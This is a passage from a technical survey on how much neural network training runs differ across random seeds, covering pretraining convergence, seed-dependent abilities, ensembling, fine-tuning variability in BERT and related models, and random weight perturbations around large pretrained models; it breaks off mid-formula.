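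Fehlauer and colleagues found broadly the same phases when models had to choose the grammatical sentence from a pair. They also compared BERT models trained from different seeds and found that these diverged and then slowly reconverged. The BERT collection had no checkpoints between the start and step 20,000, so they couldn't observe the first two phases in it.

### Agreement on common and rare words

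The average does not show the large differences between frequent and rare tokens. When the models began to use context, their agreement on frequent tokens levelled off at a fairly high value, while their agreement on rare tokens fell sharply. By the end of training, models from different seeds were less alike on rare tokens than they had been before training. They had still become better at predicting these tokens, as their losses on them fell almost continuously.

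The models' predictions ended up more alike for function words, such as "the", "she" and "might", than for nouns, verbs and adjectives. Even at 410 million weights, their predictions were no more alike than at the start when the next word was a noun, and for some types of noun they were less alike. Function words are also more frequent, but a regression that included both frequency and part of speech supported the main results.

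Models agreed most on tokens that the fully trained models predicted almost with certainty. Among other tokens, difficulty mattered little. Models disagreed about as much on tokens they gave a probability of 50% as on tokens they gave less than 1%.

One would expect this if a low average loss does not determine how a model handles rare cases. Rare words such as surnames and technical terms often convey the facts in a sentence, so two models can predict mostly the same words in a passage and still differ on the facts.

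### Outlier runs and settled answers

Most of the runs that van der Wal and colleagues studied performed much like others of the same size. They counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on four benchmarks was more than two standard deviations from the average for its size. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million weights, and they were also the only runs with sudden spikes in their loss.

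To find out when these runs went wrong, the researchers fitted a statistical model that sorted checkpoints into five states, using measurements such as the overall size and variability of the weights. Ordinary runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers entered one of the states too early, never made the usual next transition and later returned to an earlier state. Their weights had begun to differ from those of the other runs long before their test scores dropped. But the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict final performance reliably, so using it to stop a bad run early couldn't have saved much computation.

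Both outliers were at the largest size, but this is weak evidence that larger models are less stable. If two of the 50 runs had failed at random, they would have been the same size as each other about 18% of the time. Seed 3 also appears to be one of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used. If so, it is in four of their ten pairs at 410 million weights. If its predictions were unusual, their results would understate how closely ordinary runs of that size agree.

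Van der Wal and colleagues also compared the runs' answers on two sets of multiple-choice science questions. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement much as CAPA does. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end. If models choose each of four options equally often, a kappa of 0.5 means they give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The researchers suspect that agreement was high early because all the models picked the same wrong answers by default.

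Over the same period, each run's answers kept getting closer to its own final answers. In Hebbar and Hubinger's terms, runs became more consistent over time but not more consistent with one another. This does not necessarily conflict with the slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues found, because the two studies measure different things. The average over ordinary text includes many common words, while the answer to a science question may depend on a few rare ones. Kappa also depends only on the chosen answer, so a small difference in probability can affect it as much as a large one.

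### Abilities that only some seeds learn

Researchers often call an ability emergent when it seems to appear suddenly as language models grow. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that this can happen because models trained from different seeds fall into separate groups, one that learns the ability and one that doesn't. A larger model is more likely to learn it. If researchers train only one model at each size, a gradual change in these odds can look like a sudden jump.

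In one study, researchers trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models with different seeds at each size. None of the smallest models could add the longer numbers. Once models had at least three layers, or at least two attention heads per layer in a separate test of width, their scores split into a low group and a high group. The share of successful seeds then rose gradually with size. Models with only one layer failed on the longer numbers at every width, even though they were perfect on numbers of the lengths used in training.

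In this experiment, size first makes runs less alike and then more alike. If a fraction p of seeds learn an ability, two runs differ on whether they have it with probability

2p(1 − p)

The chance that two randomly chosen seeds differ in whether they learn an ability is zero when all seeds fail or all succeed, 18% when either 10% or 90% succeed, and 50% when half succeed. Whether a larger model gives more consistent results therefore depends on the ability. Added size may let nearly all seeds learn an ability that smaller models learned only sometimes, while letting only some seeds learn a harder one that smaller models never learned.

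To study larger models without pretraining them many times, Zhao and colleagues started with two Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They made 80 versions of each by replacing the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer with random ones, then training the whole network further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When questions made up 10% of the data, the versions of the smaller model fell into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because it didn't learn to give answers in the right format, and the other scored at or above 25%, the level of guessing. All 80 versions of the larger model scored around 25% or higher.

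This is weaker evidence about pretraining than separate pretraining runs would give, because all the runs at each size kept most of the weights from a single pretrained model and so varied far less. The larger model also went through the data five times and the smaller one only twice, so size may not explain the whole difference. The split mainly reflected whether a model had learned the answer format.

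The experiment does show that such a split may not show up in training loss. Across the 80 seeds, the smaller model's training loss formed a single smooth cluster, but its MMLU results formed two groups. The groups appeared whether the researchers measured accuracy or the loss on the answers, so the split is not just a result of scoring answers as right or wrong.

### Larger models that choose different rules

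The last experiment by Zhao and colleagues is closer to the example of colour and shape, because two rules fit the training examples. They trained models from scratch on simple English sentences, including examples of statements turned into questions. To form a question from "The dog who has barked can run", an English speaker moves "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A model that relies on word order might move "has" instead, because it comes first. Both rules fit the question examples in training, though other sentences in the data could favour one of them.

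The researchers then tested 80 seeds at each size on sentences where the rules give different answers. A model scores 100% if it always follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it always follows the word-order rule. When 90% of the other sentences favoured the grammatical rule, most three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

Each larger model was more consistent, tending to apply one rule throughout. But the larger models differed more from one another, because seeds that had produced similar mixtures of the two rules at three layers now produced opposite rules. A small model may be unable to represent either rule well, so extra capacity can let a model learn one rule clearly without ensuring that every seed leads to the same rule.

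Changing the data changed how likely models were to learn each rule, but some still learned the word-order rule even when all the other sentences favoured the grammatical one. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these sentences may not have been varied enough. The models were tiny and trained on artificial text, and a larger, more diverse dataset might well determine which of these two rules models learn. Even then, models could still differ on other rules that its examples don't distinguish.

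### Benchmark scores at 1.3 billion weights

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) provides evidence from complete pretraining runs of larger models. The paper mainly compares network designs, which required knowing how much scores vary by chance. To measure this, Allen-Zhu trained a standard design with 1.3 billion weights from eight seeds, on 100 billion tokens per run.

Scores differed by up to 4 percentage points on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and by up to 3 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The differences were larger on tasks that required models to find information in a document and write it out, reaching 9 points on the FDA benchmark and 8 on SWDE. Scores on HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and perplexity, which is calculated directly from the loss, were fairly stable. Scores still varied substantially when Allen-Zhu kept the order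 of the data fixed and changed only the initial weights.

Part of this spread could come from chance differences on individual questions that don't cancel out. LAMBADA has about 5,000 passages. If changing the seed affected each answer independently, the standard deviation of the score would be at most 0.7 points, and eight seeds would typically span up to about 2 points. The observed span of 4 points suggests that some runs were better at the task in general. BoolQ has about 3,300 questions, and the same calculation gives a span of up to about 2.5 points, so the observed 3 points is much weaker evidence that the runs differed in overall skill.

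All eight models were the same size, so the experiment can't show whether the spread grows or shrinks with scale. But at three times the size of the largest PolyPythias models, models with similar losses could still differ in their abilities.

### Why averaging separately trained models helps

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models with 300 million weights on 200 million tokens, going through the data 16 times. The models reached nearly the same loss, with a standard deviation of 0.008 nats across five seeds.

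Combining several such models gave much better predictions than any one of them. The researchers averaged the models' logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities. A single model had a loss of 3.57, and they estimated that the loss would approach 3.34 as they added models. This improvement of 0.23 nats is about 28 times the standard deviation of the loss across seeds. Averaging just three models gave a lower loss than 3.43, their estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

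The loss spread and the gain can differ this much because they measure different things. Averaging logits is equivalent to averaging the log probabilities and then rescaling the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. If p₁ to p_K are the predictions of K models and p̄ is the combined prediction, then

loss of p̄ = average loss of the K models − average of KL(p̄, pₖ)

The gain from averaging therefore equals the average KL divergence from the combined prediction to the individual ones. It is zero if the models make identical predictions, and it can be positive even when their overall losses are the same.

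For example, suppose two models each choose between two possible tokens. In half of all contexts, the first model gives the correct token a probability of 80% and the second gives it 20%. In the other half, these probabilities are reversed. Both models have an average loss of 0.92 nats, so the spread between their losses is zero. Averaging their logits gives the correct token a probability of 50% every time, which lowers the loss to 0.69. The gain is 0.22 nats, almost the same as in the experiment. Over millions of tokens, the places where one model does better largely cancel out those where it does worse, so the models can have similar average losses while still disagreeing on individual tokens.

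Kim and colleagues explain the gain with a theory by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li. The theory applies to data in which several features each predict the right answer, but a model does best by using all of them. A single model tends to learn only some of the features, and models trained from different seeds learn different ones, so combining the models makes use of more of the features.

Limited capacity can't be the only reason each model misses some of them. The researchers trained a new 300-million-weight model on the original text plus text written by eight of the earlier models. It reached a loss of 3.36, keeping most of the benefit of combining all eight. A network of this size can therefore represent a much better solution than ordinary training reached from any one seed.

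The training procedure also affects how much the models disagree. When Kim and colleagues halved the weight decay and doubled the number of passes over the data, the loss of individual models rose to about 3.71, but the estimated loss for a large group of them averaged together fell to 3.27. The gain from averaging, which is one measure of how much the models disagree, was about 0.44 nats, nearly twice as large as before.

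The paper also provides some evidence about size. The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks for single models and for groups of five, all trained on the same 200 million tokens.

| Weights per model | One model | Five models averaged | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 56.2% | 59.4% | 3.2 |
| 300 million | 58.5% | 63.0% | 4.5 |
| 600 million | 59.1% | 63.5% | 4.4 |
| 1.4 billion | 58.9% | 64.4% | 5.5 |

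The gain in accuracy was larger at 1.4 billion weights than at 150 million, so there is no sign that larger models have less to learn from one another. However, the gain measures disagreement only indirectly, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, and the training settings changed with size.

Averaging the models' weights instead of their logits reduced accuracy to nearly chance. This suggests that the separate runs ended in different loss basins, but it is weak evidence about how differently the models behaved.

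### What becomes more alike with size

Convergence is clearest in predictions on ordinary text, where larger models trained on the same data agree more closely across seeds. Most of this evidence comes from models with at least 730 training tokens per weight. Kim and colleagues trained models with fewer than two tokens per weight and repeated the data many times. Disagreement between those models doesn't contradict the trend that Fehlauer and colleagues found, but it shows that adding weights doesn't always produce that trend.

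Models that agree more on average can still differ on rare words and particular abilities. Models with up to 410 million weights don't converge comparably on rare words. Increasing model size can make runs more alike in a particular ability if most seeds already learn it, or less alike if the larger model is only just able to learn it. The only direct comparison of model sizes on training data consistent with two rules found that larger models differed more across seeds in which rule they followed.

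These results come from different models and tasks, and no experiment here follows all of these behaviours across the whole range of sizes. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights, trained from different seeds on 210 billion tokens, but the intermediate checkpoints were not public when they wrote. Repeating the comparison of rare words on models like these would show whether agreement eventually spreads beyond common text.

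## Whether fine-tuning one pretrained model gives the same result each time

When one base language model is fine-tuned on the same data in separate runs, the resulting models vary a great deal on unfamiliar inputs. If the argument from pretraining is right, the results should be nearly the same each time, and early experiments on image networks had seemed to support this.

### Image networks that share a basin

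Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained some ResNet-50 image classifiers from weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs and others from random weights. Each classifier trained on 50,000 images from one of four new collections. Three collections showed 345 kinds of object, as photographs, clip art or quick sketches, and the fourth contained chest X-rays showing signs of five conditions. The final layer started from random weights in every run.

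The researchers then measured how well blends of two trained networks' weights classified test images. Pairs of fine-tuned networks generally showed no barrier, and some blends did slightly better than either original. For a pair trained on photographs, the error rate in the basin averaged 21.1%, and blends typically came within 0.4 points of that. Pairs trained from scratch had clear barriers. Giving both networks the same random starting weights made these barriers only slightly smaller, so a shared starting point isn't enough to remove them. Some training must already have shaped the shared weights, as Frankle and colleagues found when they copied networks at different stages of training.

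The fine-tuned networks also ended up closer together than networks trained from scratch. On clip art, the straight-line distance between the weights of two fine-tuned networks was 178, compared with 822 for two networks trained from scratch. A fine-tuned network was only 157 away from the base model. Two runs that moved that far in unrelated directions would end up about 222 apart, so the runs moved in partly similar directions. Changing the seed therefore affected the weights much less than it did in training from scratch, but the resulting difference was still larger than the change that fine-tuning made to the base model.

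On chest X-rays, but not on clip art, fine-tuned networks made more similar mistakes than networks trained from scratch. Both kinds of network were about equally accurate on the X-rays, but for each of the five conditions, the number of images that one network got right and the other got wrong was 16% to 32% lower for a fine-tuned pair than for a pair trained from scratch. On clip art, the fine-tuned networks were much more accurate, at about 74% compared with 58%, but each network in a fine-tuned pair shared about 84% of its mistakes with the other, compared with about 87% for a pair trained from scratch.

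Two networks can also share a basin after being fine-tuned on different data. Neyshabur and colleagues blended networks fine-tuned on different image collections, such as photographs and clip art. They again found no barrier, and performance rose in the middle. The lack of a barrier between two fine-tuned networks is therefore weak evidence that they would behave alike on unfamiliar images. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned their image network 30 times from one set of weights, and the results did vary on low-contrast images.

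### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for judging whether the second sentence follows from the first. The runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

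On ordinary test pairs, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the pairs. Of the 9,815 pairs, 6,526 were answered correctly by all 100 runs and 526 were answered incorrectly by all 100.

The researchers then used HANS, a test of whether a model understands sentence structure or takes shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. This often works on MNLI, but "The pilot thanked the judge" does not follow from "The judge thanked the pilot". The table shows how often the runs correctly rejected conclusions such as "The pilot thanked the clerk", with an invented example for each type. Random guessing would score 50%.

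| Type of first sentence | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped ("The clerk thanked the pilot") | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Extra phrase ("The judge near the clerk thanked the pilot") | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause ("The judge thanked the pilot who the clerk saw") | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Joined nouns ("The judge thanked the pilot and the clerk") | 12% | 45% | 72% |
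| Passive ("The pilot was thanked by the clerk") | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Averaged over all five types, the scores ranged from 5% to 55%, even though the same runs were within 1.2 points of each other on the ordinary test. The runs were fairly consistent on the other five main categories in HANS.

All 100 runs got almost every passive sentence wrong. Whatever role chance played in the other sentence types, BERT and the MNLI data determined the result here.

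McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can reach many solutions that are about equally attractive, so small random differences decide which one a run reaches. Researchers had to look at the weights to test this.

### Basins that match different shortcuts

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) blended the weights of every pair of the same 100 models, moving from all of one model to all of the other in steps of one tenth. They calculated each blend's loss on the same 512 ordinary test pairs.

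The usual barrier compares the loss along the line between two models with the loss at its ends, so it can miss a hump. Suppose the loss is 0.50 at both ends, falls to 0.40 near each end and rises to 0.48 in the middle. The barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.50, but a hump of 0.08 still separates the two dips. Juneja and colleagues therefore measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line, which they call the convexity gap, and grouped models that had small gaps between them.

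The models fell into two groups, of 88 and 12. Loss stayed low along lines between models in the same group, but lines between models in different groups usually crossed a loss barrier. Differences in neuron order didn't explain the split, since a standard matching method showed that the neurons were already aligned.

The 12 models correctly rejected an average of only 9.6% of the misleading word-overlap pairs, compared with 30.1% for the other 88, although their ordinary test scores were only half a point lower. Neither group had learned the intended rule. The 12 seemed to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words. The 88 relied more on structure, but this led them to a different shortcut. They tended to treat any complete clause inside a sentence as true, so that "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would imply that the artist slept.

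Given the groups' averages, the split into 88 and 12 models explains only about 30% of the variance in word-overlap scores. Nearly all the rest is among the 88. Models in the large group that were closer to the small one behaved somewhat more like it, so the differences are partly a matter of degree. Runs that share a basin tend to behave more alike, but they can still differ considerably.

The researchers also found groups on other tasks, but these were less closely linked to behaviour. They fine-tuned 100 models to recognise duplicate questions, and these again formed two groups. The groups' average scores on questions with scrambled word order differed only slightly, at 0.436 and 0.424 out of 1. Of 48 models trained to judge whether sentences were grammatical, 47 formed one group, and the remaining model did best on sentences from unfamiliar sources.

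Longer fine-tuning did not bring the question models into one group. Some that started near the boundary drifted towards the larger group, but those well inside either group moved closer to that group's centre. This is the pattern Hebbar and Hubinger describe, in which runs differ and each stays on its early course.

### How much the random choices matter

With less fine-tuning data, even ordinary test scores can vary widely. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-large, which has 340 million weights, 2,100 times. The standard deviation of accuracy was 6.9 points on RTE, which has only 2,500 training examples, and 0.28 points on SST, which has 67,000 labelled extracts from film reviews. Part of the difference comes from failed runs on the study's three smaller data sets, where some models ended up no better than one that always gives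 the most common answer.

The researchers also separated the two sources of randomness by pairing each set of starting weights for the final layer with each data order. The final layer has 2,048 weights, or 0.0006% of the network. Yet on RTE, changing only these starting weights gave a standard deviation of 6.7 points, and changing only the data order gave 6.6. If the two effects did not interact, changing both would give about 9.4 points, but it gave 6.9. The result seems to depend mostly on the specific combination of weights and data order, so changing either one is almost like starting with a new seed.

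However, one set of starting weights for the final layer gave the best average result on two tasks, the second best on another and the third best on the fourth. Dodge and colleagues don't explain why.

Image classifiers' scores varied much less. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* describes three pretrained networks, each fine-tuned on ImageNet with 50 seeds. For each network, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.08 to 0.11 points, and the best and worst seeds were about half a point apart. Small networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.20 points, which suggests that pretraining halved the spread.

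In that comparison, the data and the network differ as well as the starting point, and ImageNet's larger test set reduces chance differences in the scores. The ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained from scratch on ImageNet are a closer comparison. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, the same as the fine-tuned ResNet-50's. Pretraining may still have made the networks agree more on individual images, but there is little sign that it made their average accuracy more consistent.

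### When fine-tuning keeps the base model's cue

Fine-tuning runs can also agree because they all leave a behavior of the base model unchanged. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* by adding a small box to CIFAR-10 images, with the position of the box indicating the class. They trained ResNet-18 networks on data in which 60% to 90% of the images had a box, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes.

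To see what a network relied on, the researchers kept the box in each image and replaced the picture behind it with one of another class. A network that used only the box would predict the box's class every time, while one that ignored the box would predict it about 10% of the time. Networks first trained with boxes in 90% of their images predicted the box's class 90.7% of the time after fine-tuning with small steps, and 46.6% of the time after fine-tuning with medium steps. Their accuracies on images without a box were much closer, at 64.7% and 67.2%, so an ordinary test would have largely missed the difference.

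A simple model shows why the cue can survive. Suppose a network's output is

f = as + bc

where s is a signal from the object's shape, c is a signal from the box, and a and b are weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to b is the gradient with respect to f multiplied by c. On images without a box, c is zero, so the gradient for b is zero too. Fine-tuning can improve a, but it leaves b exactly as it was, and the network uses the box again as soon as one appears. In a real network, the same weights help to compute both signals, so large changes meant to improve the use of shape can disrupt the use of the box.

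In related experiments, Lubana and colleagues fine-tuned networks for longer and tested points on the line between each network's weights before and after fine-tuning. With small or medium steps, there was no barrier and the network kept relying on the box. With large steps, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. But large steps can destroy much of what a network learned in pretraining, so fine-tuning may need nearly as much data as training from scratch.

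The one exception was when every original image had a box that matched its class. The network had then learned to use only the box, so fine-tuning had to build up its use of shape almost from nothing, and even small steps changed what it relied on.

The researchers conjecture that two networks must rely on different features if a barrier separates them even after their neurons are reordered. They accept that networks using different features could sometimes connect without a barrier. They also designed a fine-tuning method that pushes a network across a barrier, using some images with boxes and some without. After this fine-tuning, networks that had seen boxes in 60% of their original images chose the box's class only about 9% of the time, while their accuracy on images without boxes stayed at 74%.

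These experiments compare networks before and after fine-tuning and report accuracies averaged over three seeds, so they don't measure how much runs differ. But the results suggest that gentle fine-tuning can make runs agree by preserving a cue they all inherit. If the base model has learned an unwanted shortcut and the new data include no examples that test it, additional runs will probably give the same bad result.

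### Evidence from larger language models

The BERT experiments are now mainly of historical interest, since current language models are far larger and are trained on much more text. Researchers have repeated only parts of the comparison on newer models. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which uses three fine-tuning seeds to study cognitive biases, notes that such comparisons are rare because fine-tuning large models is expensive.

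*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) provides the most direct recent evidence about safety. The researchers fine-tuned models five times in each setting, changing only the seed, and measured how harmful their answers were. Harmfulness rose substantially over the base model in every case, but the size of the increase varied between runs. The widest range came from a Llama model with about a billion weights, which scored from 0.73 to 0.82 after four passes through Dolly, a set of example instructions and responses. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, that range would imply a standard deviation of about 0.04, but the typical figure across settings is probably lower.

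Average harmfulness could hide larger differences, as the average MNLI score did. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) proposes measuring both the spread of fine-tuned language models' scores and how often the models give the same prediction for the same input.

Recent work on the weights mostly concerns model merging, in which developers combine several fine-tuned models into one by averaging or otherwise blending their weights. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned from one base are much better connected along straight lines than models trained independently. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) likewise reports that such linear connectivity typically requires either shared early training or a reordering of neurons. Both papers base this claim partly on the earlier image experiments, so they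 do not independently confirm it.

*Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measures barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that restricts the change in each weight matrix to a simple form with far fewer adjustable numbers. Barriers between pairs of specialised models grew during fine-tuning but stayed below 0.35, even after the models had badly overfitted. The researchers suggest that LoRA's restriction keeps the models in the base model's basin. A barrier of 0.35 isn't trivial, though. If it is in nats per token, the worst blend gives correct tokens about 30% less probability, on a geometric average, than the original models do. The pairs were also specialised models rather than repeats of one run, so these results are little evidence about the effect of the seed.

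None of these studies fine-tunes a large language model many times on the same data and compares the runs' ordinary scores, their behaviour on unfamiliar inputs and the loss barriers between them, so it's hard to tell whether the wide spread on HANS was specific to BERT.

### Pretraining length, model size or the fine-tuning recipe

Longer pretraining could plausibly make runs agree. Juneja and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, which Kirk gives as an example of a model like BERT with longer pretraining. The RoBERTa runs did much better on the misleading word-overlap pairs and did not form clear groups.

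But RoBERTa also had a slightly different training objective and different settings, so longer pretraining may not be why the distinct groups disappeared. The barriers between RoBERTa runs were still on a similar scale to those between BERT runs, so the loss of the groups is a weaker result than finding that all the runs share one basin.

Neyshabur and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from images. They fine-tuned networks from different points in one pretraining run. On photographs and clip art, accuracy kept improving with later starting points until about the 60th pass through ImageNet, while on sketches it levelled off at about the tenth. They suggest that pretraining enters its final basin partway through, after which the exact starting point matters less. If so, the amount of pretraining needed depends on how closely the new task resembles the old one. But these results concern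 accuracy, and they did not check in this experiment whether runs from later starting points agreed more with each other.

Larger size is a poor explanation for consistent fine-tuning results. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* reports 1,000 fine-tunings each of BERT-base and BERT-large on MRPC, a test of recognising whether two sentences have the same meaning. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 percentage points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large. After removing the variation due to the limited number of test examples, the estimates were 0.21 and 2.08 points, so BERT-large's true performance varied about ten times as much.

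Some of this gap may be due to training failures, since Dodge and colleagues saw runs of BERT-large fail on the same task. A training recipe that works for a small model may be unstable for a larger one. But failures are unlikely to explain the results of Zhong and colleagues, whose larger models differed more in their predictions after fine-tuning even though their overall accuracy hardly varied.

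There is better evidence for the effect of the fine-tuning recipe, because researchers can change the recipe while keeping the base model fixed. The final layer normally starts from random weights, which makes the first few updates to the rest of the network almost arbitrary. Juneja and colleagues tried training the final layer alone before fine-tuning the whole of BERT. Training only that layer is a convex problem, so it has no separate basins, and every run should begin the main stage of fine-tuning from nearly the same place. With this change, the convexity gaps became much smaller and the runs no longer grouped strongly.

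So at least some of the divergence between BERT runs came from how researchers fine-tuned the model, not from how long it had been pretrained. But scores on the misleading word-overlap pairs changed only slightly, which suggests that much of the variation in behaviour remained. The MNLI data still contained few examples that penalise relying on shared words instead of sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues point out that developers could instead use training data that cover more kinds of sentence. Enough pairs like "The judge thanked the pilot" and "The pilot thanked the judge" would penalise the shortcut whatever the seed.

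## How many different solutions lie close to a large pretrained model

Fine-tuning usually moves a model only a short way from its starting weights, so the solutions near those weights partly determine how much the results can vary. Researchers can explore this region without training by randomly changing a model's weights and testing the altered copies. Gan and Isola (2026) did this with language models of different sizes in *Neural Thickets*. Random changes nearly always harmed the smallest model but often improved the largest ones on particular tasks. Gan and Isola call a neighbourhood full of such improvements a thicket.

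### How often random changes help

Gan and Isola used instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. To every weight they added a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation σ of 0.005, then scored the altered copy on a task. They define solution density as the probability that the score rises by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(w + ε) ≥ s(w) + m]

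where w is the original weights, ε is the noise and s is the score. When m is zero, density is the share of copies that match or beat the original. Among 500 copies at each size, this share rose from 0% in the smallest model to 64% in the largest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On Countdown, which asks for a sum that reaches a target number, it rose from 8% to 60%.

Noise that only flipped a few nearly tied answers would match or beat the original model about half the time. Most of the rise could therefore come from larger models withstanding the noise better rather than having more good solutions around them. Density also rose with model size when a change had to improve on the original by a larger margin, such as 5%, which is better evidence that some of the changes help.

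To find out whether the same copies improve at everything, the researchers ranked 500 copies of each model on seven tasks, covering mathematics, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and chemistry. Their measure of diversity, spectral discordance, is

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks)

D is 0 if the same copies perform best on every task, and 1 if a copy's rank on one task does not predict its rank on another. D rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists, which improve on some tasks and get worse on others.

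Luck with the test questions also raises D. If the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8 but luck causes half the variation in each score, the measured correlation falls to 0.4 and D rises from 0.2 to 0.6. In a small model, the noise probably damages the model enough to lower scores on every task together, which keeps D low. Copies of a large model may differ so little that luck accounts for more of their ranking, so some of the trend could appear without any increase in specialisation.

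### Three neighbourhoods in a small experiment

To study what produces a thicket, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue one-dimensional signals, such as straight lines, sine waves and square waves. The network predicts each new value from the previous ones, including its own predictions. They made 1,000 noisy copies of the network and gave each one the start of a straight line.

Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed the predictions, and no copy continued the line well. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, the copies continued the line in many different ways, and the best followed it closely. After pretraining only on straight lines, the original network was already almost perfect, and the copies behaved much like it.

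These cases differ in pretraining rather than size, so varied data alone can put many different functions close to a network's weights. Huh and colleagues argue that training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Both can be true. A network that has learned many kinds of curve may need one particular representation to do so, and small changes to its weights can then make it favour one kind over another when the start of a curve is ambiguous.

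### How far the noise moves a model

Adding noise with the same standard deviation σ to every weight moves a larger model further. The typical distance is σ√N for a model with N weights. With σ = 0.005, that is about 110 at 0.5 billion weights and about 890 at 32 billion, so the density figures compare neighbourhoods of very different sizes. Wider networks also tend to have smaller weights, which makes the same noise a larger relative change for them. The largest models' tolerance of this noise is impressive, but a small model might have plenty of good solutions at a shorter distance.

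Gan and Isola's own results show some sign of this. With noise of 0.005, none of the copies of the smallest model matched the original on GSM8K. In another experiment, they made 5,000 copies with noise between 0.001 and 0.003, kept the 50 that did best on 200 examples, and had them vote on each answer. This method, called RandOpt, raised the same model's accuracy from 39.9% to 54.1%. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (2026) instead scales the noise to suit the network's architecture, as Isola suggested.

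### Whether the gains come from better solutions

RandOpt matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods on most of the tasks Gan and Isola tried, although it combined 50 votes per question and those methods gave one answer. Part of its gain over the original model came from better formatting. With a 3-billion-weight model on GSM8K, RandOpt gained credit for 19.0% of the test questions by fixing the format of correct answers that the marking program had rejected, and for another 12.3% by correcting wrong answers. Formatting thus accounts for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers.

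Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model a fixed random preference for some tokens by adding random numbers to its logits, then selected copies and took votes as before. In a matched comparison on 28 model-task pairs, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable on 22, and each was better on three. For strong models, a vote among ordinary random samples from the unaltered model also produced much of the gain. Varied answers, selection and voting can therefore explain RandOpt's success without any special solutions near the original weights.

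Selection scores also overstated how good individual copies were. On Countdown, the best altered copy of a 7-billion-weight model beat the original by 11 points on the 200 examples used for selection, but by only 2.4 points on new ones. At this accuracy, a score on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.3 points. If luck affected each score independently, the best of 1,000 equally good copies would score about 11 points above average. On new questions, copies from the selected group averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen copies 69.4% and the original 67.7%.

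This criticism applies more strongly to RandOpt than to the density measurements, which involved no voting and covered models with up to 32 billion weights. Dufour and colleagues tested models with only up to 7 billion weights, and they don't rule out useful structure nearby. They also show that a linear approximation, in which weight noise shifts the logits, predicts about 90% of the changes in the model's top token when the noise is 0.001, but only 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. The density measurements used noise of 0.005, so its effect is more complicated than this approximation describes.

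### Random noise and gradient training reach different places

Training may not reach a solution that random noise can reach. Noise moves the weights evenly across all directions. In a model with 32 billion weights, a typical sample moves them 890 in total but only about 0.005 along any particular direction, including the one that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves along that direction at every step. Nearly all of the noise therefore moves the weights in directions in which nothing in training pushes them.

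Evolution strategies, an older family of methods, use the samples differently from RandOpt. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) explains that they start with the same kind of noisy copies, but combine all the scores to estimate the gradient and use it to update a single model. RandOpt keeps the best copies as separate models.

Solution density measures how much of the space around a pretrained model contains good solutions, but which of them training can reach depends on where it goes within that space. The BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned are better evidence about which solutions training reaches, even though they are far smaller.

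### How few directions fine-tuning needs

Earlier work had already found that good solutions are easy to reach from a pretrained model. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, restricted fine-tuning to a small number of random directions. If w₀ is the pretrained weights, the fine-tuned weights are

w = w₀ + Pv

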